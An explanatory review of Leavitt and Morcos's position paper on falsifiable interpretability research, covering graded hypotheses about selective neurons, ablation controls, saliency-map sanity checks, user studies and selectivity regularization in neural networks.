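# Leavitt and Morcos on falsifiable interpretability research

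## The 2020 paper and how it grades a hypothesis

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) is a position paper that Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos wrote while working at Facebook AI Research. Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs. Leavitt and Morcos argue that too much of this research relies on unchecked intuitions drawn from striking pictures and single examples. They want researchers to state falsifiable hypotheses, which means specifying in advance what result would show a hypothesis to be wrong.

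Leavitt and Morcos posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 22 October 2020 and presented it on 11 December at a workshop of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. According to NeurIPS's *ML Retrospectives, Surveys & Meta-Analyses (ML-RSA)* (2020), the workshop was for papers that evaluate a sub-field's actual progress. The workshop version, Morcos and Leavitt's *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, lists Morcos first and differs in a few details. On 20 June 2021 Morcos presented the argument in a lecture at a tutorial of CVPR, a computer vision conference. The slides, Morcos and Leavitt's *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2021), add lists of pros and cons for each of the paper's example hypotheses, which are in places sharper than the paper.

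A neural network is a chain of layers, each made of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. This produces the neuron's activation, one number for each input to the network. Training adjusts the weights, often many millions of them, until the network's outputs are right on a large set of examples. The nonlinear functions make a trained network hard to analyze with pencil and paper, so researchers experiment on it instead. The most important experiment for this section is ablation, in which a researcher switches off a neuron, usually by setting its activation to zero, and measures how the network's behavior changes.

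### Why unchecked intuition misleads

The paper opens with an example from statistics, the Gaussian (normal) distribution. In one dimension it is a bell curve, and about 68% of samples from a standard Gaussian lie within 1 unit of the center. In two dimensions it looks like a rounded hill. Anyone who extrapolates from these two pictures will expect samples to cluster around the center in 10,000 dimensions too.

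The arithmetic goes the other way. A sample from a standard Gaussian in 10,000 dimensions is a list of 10,000 independent numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Its squared distance from the center is the sum of the squares of those numbers. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean 10,000 and a standard deviation of √20,000, or about 141. The distance itself is the square root of that sum:

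√(10,000 ± 141) ≈ 100 ± 0.7

Nearly every sample therefore lies about 100 from the center, in a shell less than a few units thick. Only about one in 100,000 comes closer than 97. Leavitt and Morcos compare the shape to a soap bubble. The density is highest at the center, as the bell curve suggests, but there is almost no volume there for samples to occupy, as Vershynin explains in his textbook *High-Dimensional Probability*. He proves that in *n* dimensions most samples stay in a shell of constant thickness around the radius √*n*.

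A blog post, *Gaussian measures in high dimension* (2018), accidentally illustrates the same point. Its author reasons that the variance of the distance should be roughly zero in high dimensions because the mean distance approaches √*n*. The author then draws 1,000 samples and finds a standard deviation of around 0.7 in up to 100,000 dimensions. This simple measurement showed that the approximation was too coarse, since the variance settles at one half.

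The example applies to neural networks because a layer with 10,000 neurons is a space with 10,000 dimensions. Leavitt and Morcos make this connection using a case from the machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár. Suppose a neuron responds to images of random static, in which every pixel is drawn from a Gaussian. Researchers often study what a neuron detects through feature visualization, finding or generating an image that activates the neuron as strongly as possible. Here the method may return a plain gray square, which is the center of the Gaussian but looks nothing like the static that the neuron responds to in practice. A researcher who saw only that square would be fairly confident in a wrong description of the neuron.

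Leavitt and Morcos still consider intuition indispensable for finding questions worth asking, and they prefer an intuitive method to an unintuitive one when the two are otherwise equal. But they object that researchers often stop investigating once a picture feels like an explanation. Researchers who stop there assume that the method reflects something real about the network and that the examples shown are typical of what they illustrate.

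Leavitt and Morcos name five obstacles to better practice. The main one is a shortage of clear hypotheses that specify which outcomes would count for and against them. A picture may suggest a hypothesis that a quite different experiment then tests, so the interpretability method need not do the testing. Second, researchers seldom verify that what their methods measure matters to how the network works. The third obstacle, the appeal of pictures, makes this worse, because a vivid image gives a feeling of comprehension whether or not it is faithful. The fourth is a lack of quantification. Nobody can inspect pictures for every model, training setting and input that a general claim covers, and a researcher who inspects a few may unintentionally pick the flattering ones. Fifth, few researchers who invent methods to help people understand a network run controlled experiments to see whether people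 do understand it better. The paper's conclusion lists only four obstacles, omitting the shortage of clear hypotheses, which they had called the primary one.

Their four recommendations answer these obstacles fairly directly:

- Make and test clear, specific, falsifiable hypotheses, preferably about what causes the network's behavior.
- Distrust a picture in proportion to how intuitive it feels, and show where an example falls among other examples.
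- Quantify wherever possible, because "an unquantifiable hypothesis risks being an unfalsifiable hypothesis".
- If a method is supposed to help people, test it on people.

Leavitt and Morcos grant that researchers cannot quantify every method. They offer their list as a usable collection of good practice and don't claim that it is new. Others had asked for more rigor before them. By their account, Zachary Lipton in 2018 and Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim in 2017 wanted to clarify what interpretability means, what it is for, and how researchers should practice it. Leavitt and Morcos mostly leave the definitions alone and concentrate on practice. Technical faults had also come to light in two popular families of methods after those earlier calls for rigor, so Leavitt and Morcos could ask how researchers had come to trust those methods.

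The word "falsifiable" comes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper, whom Leavitt and Morcos quote more than they use his theory. The slides quote *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, where Popper holds that a statement must be falsifiable to be about reality. The workshop version opens with a passage from *The Poverty of Historicism*, where he argues that confirmations have little value to a scientist who has not looked for refutations, because "if we are uncritical we shall always find what we want". The first passage sets a condition on the form of a claim and the second on the scientist's conduct. A researcher could easily meet the first without the second by writing down a falsifiable hypothesis and never trying to falsify it. Leavitt and Morcos ask for both when they tell researchers to make *and test* such hypotheses.

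### Four versions of one claim

The most practical part of the paper rewrites one idea about feature-selective neurons three times. A neuron's selectivity is how much more strongly it responds to one class or feature than to others. For example, a neuron selective for curves has high activations when the image contains curves and low ones otherwise. Researchers had found many such neurons and based explanations of networks on them.

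The version of the hypothesis that Leavitt and Morcos grade as very weak is that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN [deep neural network] function". Nobody has defined "foundation", so no experiment could count against the claim, and two researchers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether it is true. The best available opposite, that selective neurons are *not* the foundation, is just as vague.

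The weak version predicts that if feature selectivity is important to the network, a search should find feature-selective neurons. Finding none would refute it. This is a small but real improvement, and Morcos and Leavitt's slides list three difficulties. One is that a search may fail only because it used the wrong method. For instance, a researcher who sorts test images into cats, cars and boats could easily miss a neuron that responds to curves, because all three groups contain curves. The weak version is therefore falsifiable in principle, but its defenders can explain away almost any negative result.

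The other two difficulties arise when the search succeeds. First, some neurons will look selective by luck. If 5% of neurons would pass the cut-off for "selective" by chance, a layer of 1,000 neurons should contain about 50 of them even if selectivity means nothing, so finding 50 would not support the claim. The weak version gives no such baseline, the number to expect if the claim were false. Second, a neuron can be selective without the network using it.

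In the average version, the claim becomes causal. If feature selectivity is necessary for the network to reach its best test accuracy (the share of new examples it labels correctly), then ablating selective neurons should lower that accuracy. This version replaces "important" with "necessary", and a search with a definite experiment and measurement. According to the slides, it still lacks a baseline and a rival explanation. Ablating any neuron at all might lower accuracy.

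The strong version of the hypothesis predicts the size of the effect. Ablating neurons selective for a feature such as curves should lower accuracy on images containing that feature, such as those of round objects, in proportion to each neuron's selectivity. This version also includes a rival hypothesis, discussed below. Its only fault listed in the slides is wordiness.

An invented example shows what the extra words add. Suppose a network has four curve neurons, with selectivities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and a researcher ablates them one at a time and measures the accuracy lost on round objects. If the losses are 1.1, 1.9, 3.2 and 3.9 percentage points, they are roughly proportional to selectivity, at about 5 points per unit. The strong version's prediction about single neurons has then passed a test it could have failed.

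Now suppose that each ablation lowers accuracy by about 2 points. The average version passes because accuracy dropped every time. The strong version fails because ablating the neuron with a selectivity of 0.8 does no more damage than ablating the one with 0.2. Suppose the researcher also ablates some neurons at random as a baseline. If these ablations lower accuracy by about 2 points each, the average version's success shows nothing about the curve neurons in particular. If they lower it by only 0.1 points, the four curve neurons do matter, though for some reason other than their degree of selectivity. A weaker causal claim can therefore survive when the strong version fails, and the researcher needs the baseline to tell whether it does.

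The rival explanation is that the network represents curves across many neurons and not in any single one. Think of each neuron's activation as one axis of a space, so that the state of a layer is a point in it. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of many neurons, treated as one quantity. To ablate a direction, a researcher works out how far the layer's activation vector **a** extends along it and subtracts that part:

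**a**′ = **a** − (**a** · **v**) **v**

where **v** is a vector of length 1 that points in the chosen direction. If **v** points along a single axis, this is the same as setting one neuron to zero. Leavitt and Morcos predict that if the network relies more on directions than on single neurons, ablating a curve-selective direction that lies along no single axis should lower accuracy in proportion to its selectivity, and by more than ablating single neurons does.

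The baseline here is the loss from zeroing single neurons, which is not quite enough. Removing a direction changes many neurons at once and may move the layer's state much further than zeroing one neuron would, so a larger loss might only reflect a larger disturbance. A fair control is to move the layer's state along a random direction by the same distance that the curve ablation moved it. The distance has to be matched because ablating a random direction would do almost nothing. Vershynin shows that two random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, with a typical overlap of about 1/√*n*. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, a random direction would capture only about 1% of the length of the activation vector, and nearly any direction that a researcher chose on purpose would look important beside it.

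In the invented example, suppose that ablating the curve direction lowers performance on round objects by 7 points, while ablating the most selective neuron lowers it by 3.9. If a random perturbation of the same size lowers performance by only half a point, the 7-point drop has something to do with curves. If the random perturbation also lowers it by 7 points, any perturbation of that size would have caused the drop, and the rival hypothesis gains no support.

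Even with this control, the two predictions are less opposed than the paper suggests by joining them with "alternatively". If four neurons each carry part of the information about curves, removing a direction that combines all four should impair performance more than removing any one of them, and both predictions can be true. Leavitt and Morcos also credit the strong version with separating what is necessary from what is sufficient. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier warning that ablating single neurons cannot show whether selectivity is sufficient for good performance. The strong version is best read as a large improvement on the other three, though still an unfinished design.

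### When a prediction fails

An old philosophical objection applies to any standard of this kind. A hypothesis yields a prediction only when combined with assumptions about the instruments, the conditions and the measurements, so a failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The weak hypothesis described earlier runs into this problem when a search finds no selective neurons because the searcher used the wrong method.

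The strong hypothesis can also be protected from refutation. Suppose zeroing each of the four curve neurons causes the same 2-point drop, contrary to the hypothesis's prediction. A defender could reply that the selectivity scores came from too few images, so the neurons that scored 0.2 and 0.8 hardly differ. Or setting an activation to zero may have put the later layers into a state that never occurred in training, and this may have caused the drop. Both replies might be correct. But if a defender can always make another such reply, no result can refute the hypothesis, and it is falsifiable only in its wording.

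Leavitt and Morcos do not use this name for the problem, but their first recommendation contains an answer to it. To test a hypothesis, they write, a researcher must be able to tell whether a result comes from a property of the method or of the network. This requires testing the method separately. For the curve neurons, a researcher could compute the selectivity scores twice, using two separate sets of images. If the two sets rank the neurons differently, the scores are unreliable and the experiment has refuted nothing. If the rankings agree, someone defending the hypothesis can no longer blame the scores for being unreliable. The researcher could also try the ablation on a small network with a curve neuron built in by hand, where the right answer is already known.

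These checks do not remove the objection, because each has its own assumptions. For example, a hand-built network may differ from a trained one in exactly the respect that matters. But the checks turn a general possibility of error into specific suspicions that experiments can test one at a time, which is probably as much as any experimental science can do. They work best if the researcher settles them before the main result is in, so that the choice can't be shaped by a need to explain that result away.

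Leavitt and Morcos take their example of such a check from saliency maps, pictures that mark the parts of an input that a method scores as most important to the network's output. A map that traces the outline of a cat might reflect what the network has learned about cats. It might also reflect only the outline itself, in which case an edge detector, a simple program with no access to the network, would draw much the same picture.

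## Checking that an explanation depends on the model: saliency maps

The simplest saliency map is a picture of a gradient. Take a network that gives each class a score, and an image that it labels "cat". For each pixel *i*, the map records how fast the cat score *S* changes as that pixel's value *x*ᵢ changes:

*E*ᵢ = ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ

If raising a pixel's value by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, the gradient there is about 3. Backpropagation, the calculation that researchers use to train networks, gives this gradient for every pixel in one pass. Drawing an image in which pixels with large gradients are bright produces a heatmap.

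*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* notes that gradient-based saliency maps tend to emphasize edges, which also attract the human eye. Leavitt and Morcos imagine a heatmap that highlights a cat's ears, from which a viewer concludes that the network recognizes cats by their ears. This seems plausible because a person might point to the ears too, but the map may highlight them only because of their sharp outlines. Such mistakes matter most in medicine, where researchers were already using these maps to interpret chest X-rays and knee scans.

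### Sensitivity and invariance

Some checks need only a little algebra. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a requirement that they call sensitivity. If an input differs from a reference input in one feature, and the network's outputs differ, the method should give that feature some importance. Plain gradients fail this requirement even on a network with a single input:

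*f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*)

ReLU is a common nonlinear function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) is 0 at *x* = 0, rises to 1 at *x* = 1, and stays there. Going from *x* = 0 to *x* = 2 therefore raises the output from 0 to 1, and only *x* could have caused the change. But the function is flat at *x* = 2, so the gradient there is zero and the saliency map gives *x* no importance.

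Sundararajan and his co-authors proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. The method averages the gradient along the straight path from the reference to the input, then multiplies that average by the distance between them. Here the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the change in the output.

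Leavitt and Morcos add a second condition to sensitivity, that a feature the network ignores should get zero importance. They conclude that existing methods are prone to highlighting features the network ignores as well as missing features it uses. Sundararajan and colleagues state this second condition too, but their counterexamples only show methods missing features. Leavitt and Morcos also credit them with noticing that saliency studies lack a baseline in the sense of a null hypothesis. But Sundararajan and colleagues use "baseline" to mean the reference input, usually a black image, from which the calculation starts. This input doesn't show what the map would look like if the claim about the network were false.

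A map should also stay the same when nothing relevant to the network has changed. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They subtracted 1 from every pixel value and built a second network that cancels the shift. Each first-layer neuron adds a constant *b* to its weighted sum, so for a shift **m** they replaced *b* with *b* − **w** · **m**:

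**w** · (**x** + **m**) + *b* − **w** · **m** = **w** · **x** + *b*

The two networks have the same weights, activations and outputs. Plain gradients gave identical maps for both. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a popular variant, gave different maps because the shifted pixel values enter the product. Integrated gradients gave identical maps with a black reference image, which shifts with the data, but not with a fixed image of zeros. When the shift was a picture of checkered boxes, the maps differed even with the black reference, and the boxes appeared in the explanation of a digit. Shifting the reference by the same pattern would have restored the original map, but the method leaves the choice of reference to the user, who may not know that it matters.

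Another requirement, implementation invariance, is more debatable. Sundararajan and colleagues hold that two networks with the same output for every input should get the same map, however differently they compute it. For example, these two networks always agree:

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁) − 1 − ReLU(*x*₂))
*g*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁ − 1) − ReLU(*x*₂))

The two networks' inner terms differ only when *x*₁ is below 1, and then both outputs are 0. Plain gradients give the same importance scores for both networks, but layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn, gives different scores.

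The arXiv version of the position paper accepts this requirement and counts violations as a fault. In the workshop version, Leavitt and Morcos are "more circumspect". They argue that invariance is undesirable if a researcher wants to know how two networks' intermediate layers differ, but desirable if only inputs and outputs matter. In either case, they say, the researcher should find out whether the method is invariant. The workshop version's position is better, because a claim about what happens inside a network is a claim about its implementation.

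Both versions also loosen the definition by requiring identical outputs only "across a dataset". Suppose every cat photograph in a dataset shows both ears and whiskers. A network that relies on ears and one that relies on whiskers could produce identical outputs for every photograph, but a good method should give them different maps. The 2021 slides return to the original wording, which requires identical outputs for all inputs.

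### Random weights and shuffled labels

The most influential check, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), supplies the missing null hypothesis with two randomization tests. The first replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and recomputed the maps. It did this either cumulatively, from the output layer down, or one layer at a time, leaving the others trained. The second shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them, which leaves it no better than chance on new images. A map that explains what a network has learned about cats should change in both tests.

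Their main measure was rank correlation, which orders the pixels of each map by importance and compares the two orders. It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. They calculated it with and without the plus and minus signs of the importance scores. To calibrate their measures, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and the average similarity was within 0.002 of zero.

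The methods behaved very differently. Guided BackProp computes a gradient but discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. Grad-CAM makes a coarser map from the last convolutional layer, weighting each of the layer's feature maps by its effect on the class score.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
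| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Integrated gradients; gradient × input | Map looks similar, but signed rank correlation falls to about 0 | Signs change, but the digit's shape remains visible |
| Guided BackProp | No change | Visible change, but most of the digit still counts as relevant |

Guided Grad-CAM, the product of Guided BackProp and Grad-CAM, also produced the same maps when the weights were random. Adebayo and his co-authors applied Guided BackProp to a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays. The maps from the trained network and from a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable.

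They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, and the maps from Guided BackProp and its variants were the most similar to it. To see how this can happen, suppose a small network slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby filter positions are active. The pattern of activity is the same throughout a uniform patch of the image and changes at an edge, so even a random filter produces a map with visible outlines.

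*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* summarizes these results too broadly. Leavitt and Morcos write that many of the methods gave "nearly identical saliency maps" after either kind of randomization. With random weights, this is true of Guided BackProp and Guided Grad-CAM, but it is true of integrated gradients and gradient × input only if the viewer ignores signs. With shuffled labels, even Guided BackProp's maps changed visibly. The overstatement comes partly from Adebayo and colleagues, who write in their abstract that some methods are independent of both the model and the process that generated the data.

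An earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), had gone further, reporting that random and trained networks give similar explanations, both to the eye and by rank correlation. In their reply, *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) argued that integrated gradients gave this result because the analysis dropped the signs of the scores and counted black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image. With a black reference, integrated gradients give every black pixel a score of exactly zero in any network, and these shared zeros push the correlation towards 1.

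Without the black pixels, the correlation between trained and randomized networks fell to about 0.4. Sundararajan and Taly found that two maps made by multiplying the same digit by random numbers correlate at 0.424 on average, so the remaining similarity came from the image. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to 0. The later paper by Adebayo's group reports results with and without signs. Sundararajan and Taly did not claim to have shown that the maps are trustworthy, and they conceded that people look at the pictures, not the numbers.

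### What a failed randomization test shows

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a method may fail a sanity check because of the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network's map may highlight the digit, and a trained network's map may correctly do the same. The two maps then match even if the method depends fully on the network.

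To separate these explanations, Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the right answer occupies only part of the image. In one task, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided BackProp highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves for a random one, so it passed, as did the plain gradient. The evidence is mainly example maps judged by eye, the habit that the sanity checks were meant to correct. Still, the examples are enough to show that Guided BackProp can depend on the model.

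Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change when the network is randomized. A method that ignored the network and drew fresh random noise each time would get an almost perfect score. Randomizing the upper layers also leaves much of a network's behavior intact. Many networks have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and his co-authors randomized one layer of such a network, its 1,000 class scores still correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should hardly change.

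In another test, they blurred the 30 patches of each image that a map scored highest and measured how far the network's prediction fell. Guided BackProp clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients. They conclude that researchers should use randomization as a yes-or-no check, not to rank the methods that pass.

Their argument about intact behavior applies to partial randomization, so it does not explain the bone X-ray result, where every weight was random. Yona and Greenfeld's argument might explain it. But even if the task caused the failure, that map gives no evidence of what the trained network learned about bones, because an untrained network produces the same map. A failure can therefore rule out a map as evidence on one task without showing that the method fails on every task. Anyone who relies on a saliency map should run the check on the network and images that the claim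 is about.

### Whether the maps help people

People may still learn little from a map that depends on the network. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) studied a model that answers questions about images. They asked online workers to predict either whether the model would answer correctly or what its answer would be. Each worker saw one question with 100 images, 50 for training and 50 for the test.

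Telling workers the right prediction after each training image raised their accuracy at predicting success or failure from 62.7% to about 75.8%, and their accuracy at predicting the exact answer from 21.3% to 51.1%. Adding Grad-CAM maps, or maps of the model's attention weights, brought no statistically significant improvement. With only 14 workers for each combination of task and explanation, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The follow-up, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues' *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018), used 280 workers and tried giving explanations without feedback, or only during training. It again found no significant benefit.

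These studies fit poorly with Leavitt and Morcos's suggestion that the maps may fail to help because they are unrelated to the model. Grad-CAM had passed the randomization tests. In the follow-up, a small network predicted the model's failures with 73% accuracy when given the question and the Grad-CAM map, compared with 65% when given the question and ordinary image features. The maps seem to have held useful information that people did not extract.

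Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a small benefit from saliency maps. They divided 64 participants into four groups, who saw LRP maps, the network's class scores, both or neither. For each of 14 test images, participants studied 12 example images and predicted whether the network would detect a cat or a horse. Those with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045). The difference is less than one extra correct answer in 14, and random guessing would score 50%.

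### How researchers validate saliency maps now

Randomization has become a routine check on new models. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomizes an image classifier layer by layer and reports low correlations between the saliency maps before and after. Many researchers combine this with deletion tests, which remove pixels in order of importance and track how quickly the network's confidence falls. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), confidence fell faster when pixels were deleted in the order given by Grad-CAM than in a random order, with areas under the confidence curve of 0.081 and 0.211 respectively.

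But random pixels are an easy control to beat. Even an outline of the signer's hand, drawn without any network, would probably beat them. The sign-language researchers therefore needed their second check, which tested whether the map depends on the trained weights.

Deletion results also depend on the details of the test. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI scans, lists among these details the size of the removed regions, what replaces them, and which class's confidence the researcher measures. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that the method that ranks highest on one measure often ranks lowest on another, and recommends reporting several measures and where they disagree.

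Some researchers avoid part of this problem by using images whose parts they control. *ConEx* (2026) tests its maps on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with separate beaks, wings, feet, eyes and tails. Changing one part at a time shows how much the network relies on it, which gives a known answer to compare with the map. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) extends the idea to simple black-and-white images, time series and tables. A method that succeeds on artificial birds could still fail on photographs, so these tests complement checks on the network being explained.

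The heatmap highlighting the cat's ears can still suggest that the network relies on ears. A researcher could test this by blurring the ears, then equally large patches elsewhere on the cat, and comparing how much the cat score falls. Without a test like this, which could show that the ears matter no more than other patches, the heatmap is weak evidence, however persuasive it looks.

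## Checking that a neuron matters to the network

A saliency map concerns one input at a time. Researchers who study single neurons are after something broader, an account of how the network works in general, pieced together from what each neuron detects. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos put the appeal of this work down partly to the difficulty of thinking in thousands of dimensions. The activation of one neuron is much easier to think about, but they warn that focusing on it encourages three assumptions:

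- A picture of what the neuron detects represents its behavior.
- The neuron has a clearly bounded job.
- The neuron's behavior represents the network's.

### When the picture misleads

The pictures come from feature visualization. *Feature Visualization*, an article in the online journal Distill, describes the method, which starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts each pixel in whichever direction raises the neuron's activation. It uses the same kind of gradient as a saliency map, but for the neuron's activation instead of the class score. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) call visualization methods the foundation of what researchers know about the inside of networks, and question their reliability.

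Huszár's neuron, which responds to static but whose computed best image is a gray square, shows what can go wrong. For a toy version, take images of 10,000 pixels, where 0 is mid-gray, and a neuron with this activation:

*a* = 10,000 − ½(*x*₁² + *x*₂² + … )

For static, the sum of squares is again about 10,000 ± 141, so the activation is about 5,000 ± 71. Optimization pushes every pixel to 0, producing a gray square and an activation of 10,000, about 70 standard deviations above the usual value for static. The result is correct, because the gray square activates this neuron more than any other input does, but the neuron would practically never reach that activation on the static it receives. Following Leavitt and Morcos's advice to show where an example falls among others would expose this problem.

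### Removing selective neurons

The other two assumptions concern what the neuron does for the network, so testing them requires an intervention. Most of the early experiments measured class selectivity, using an index borrowed from neuroscience:

SI = (*μ*max − *μ*rest) / (*μ*max + *μ*rest)

Here *μ*max is the neuron's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and *μ*rest is its mean activation for all the other classes. A neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. A neuron that responds only to cats scores 1, and one that responds equally to every class scores 0. The index can miss useful neurons, because one that carries a little information about many classes scores low.

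Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether this score predicts how much worse a network performs without the neuron. They used a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). They set one neuron at a time to zero and measured the loss, a score of how wrong the network's predictions are, on test images. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks slide filters over the picture, so for these a "neuron" meant a whole feature map, the output of one filter at every position.

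In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective neurons tended to matter less. Early layers produced most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on highly selective neurons may be misleading, but cautioned that they had not measured selectivity for features such as curves.

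In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) removed neurons cumulatively, in order of selectivity or of how much information they carried about the class. Selectivity was again a poor guide to importance when they ranked all of a network's neurons together, but when they ranked each layer separately, removing the most selective neurons generally did the most damage.

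Both results can hold at once. Suppose two first-layer neurons have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them lowers accuracy by 6 and 8 points, respectively. Two second-layer neurons have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 3 points. Within each layer the more selective neuron matters more, but across all four the more selective neurons seem to matter less. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. In the real networks, first-layer neurons detected general features that the rest of the network relied on, while the more selective neurons in the second layer were often redundant.

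Amjad's group believes that this resolves their conflict with Morcos's group. It probably does for small, fully connected networks like their own. But Morcos's group had also analyzed the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks layer by layer, and did not find that selective neurons mattered more. Those networks used batch normalization, a method of rescaling activations during training, and Amjad's group found only a weak relationship in networks that used it. The position paper attributes the disagreement to removing one neuron versus many, but Amjad's group removed many in both of their analyses, which differed in whether they compared neurons across layers.

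Removing a neuron can also greatly reduce accuracy on some classes while barely changing overall accuracy. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing one neuron that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the average by just 0.06 points, so a researcher who looked only at the average would have missed these losses.

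One of the 365 classes will always show the largest drop, so the size of that drop needs to be compared with a baseline. With 200 test images per class, a 23-point drop is 46 images, too many to attribute to chance, and the classes that lost accuracy were ones where beds matter. Zhou and his co-authors also removed groups of neurons chosen to hurt a particular class. Removing five lowered that class's accuracy by about 28 points and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing neurons at random had a negligible effect. A neuron's selectivity was a poor predictor of overall damage but a fairly good predictor of the largest damage to any single class.

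This result is close to the strong hypothesis's prediction that removing a selective neuron should hurt performance on images containing its feature. The position paper cites the study but doesn't report the result. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) does, and adds that the class on which performance drops is not always the one the neuron is selective for.

The evidence from language models was also mixed. According to Amjad and colleagues, Dalvi and colleagues (2019) trained a simple classifier to recognize linguistic properties from a model's neurons and ranked the neurons by the weight the classifier gave them. Removing the top-ranked neurons harmed the tagging of parts of speech and meanings more than removing the same number of low-ranked ones. The position paper introduces this finding under "similar results", though it conflicts with what Morcos's group found.

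Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) removed a well-known "sentiment neuron", which tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Leavitt and Morcos report in the position paper that this had a minimal impact on the model's ability to label sentiment, but in *Selectivity considered harmful* they call the effects "equivocal". Equivocal effects are only weak evidence against the importance of single neurons.

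Leavitt and Morcos single out GAN dissection for praise. Bau and colleagues published this method in 2019 for networks that generate images. It finds sets of neurons whose manipulation controls whether things such as windows or people appear in the picture. Because the researcher changes the neurons and observes the effect on the output, the method provides evidence of causation, not just correlation. This evidence supports the idea of a bounded job for sets of neurons, but not for single neurons.

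### Penalizing selectivity during training

Redundancy limits what ablation can show. If two neurons always have the same activation, removing either may change nothing even though the network needs one of them. Amjad and colleagues saw something like this in the fourth hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 network. About 100 of the most informative neurons were enough for full performance, but they had to remove about 250 to destroy it. Selectivity can also miss neurons that matter. Two neurons could each carry no information about the class, and so have a selectivity of zero, but together determine it exactly if the answer is "cat" only when exactly one of them is active.

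A more basic limit applies whichever neurons are chosen, because the later layers of a trained network learned their weights with the removed neuron in place. Damage after its removal shows that this network had come to rely on it, but a network trained without such neurons might have found another solution and done just as well.

Leavitt and Morcos therefore intervened during training. They added the average selectivity of the neurons to the loss that training minimizes:

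loss = classification error − *α* · mean SI

Training reduces selectivity when *α* is negative, because selectivity then increases the loss, and raises it when *α* is positive. Leavitt and Morcos averaged the selectivity index within each layer and then across layers, so that layers with many neurons would not dominate the average. They left out the output layer because it has to be class-selective.

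In ResNet18, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, penalizing selectivity with *α* set to −1 lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. At *α* = −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. Reducing selectivity below about 0.10 increasingly hurt accuracy. In ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, selectivity could be reduced 2.5-fold with no loss of accuracy, and 20-fold with a loss of about 2 percentage points. Rewarding selectivity hurt accuracy in every network Leavitt and Morcos tried, and in ResNet18 it eventually fell to about 25%.

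Under the penalty, a network could in principle move its selectivity from single neurons to combinations of them. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the most selective combinations. These were more selective than single neurons, as expected after a search, but they also became less selective as the penalty grew. The penalty had therefore suppressed selectivity rather than just shifting it to combinations.

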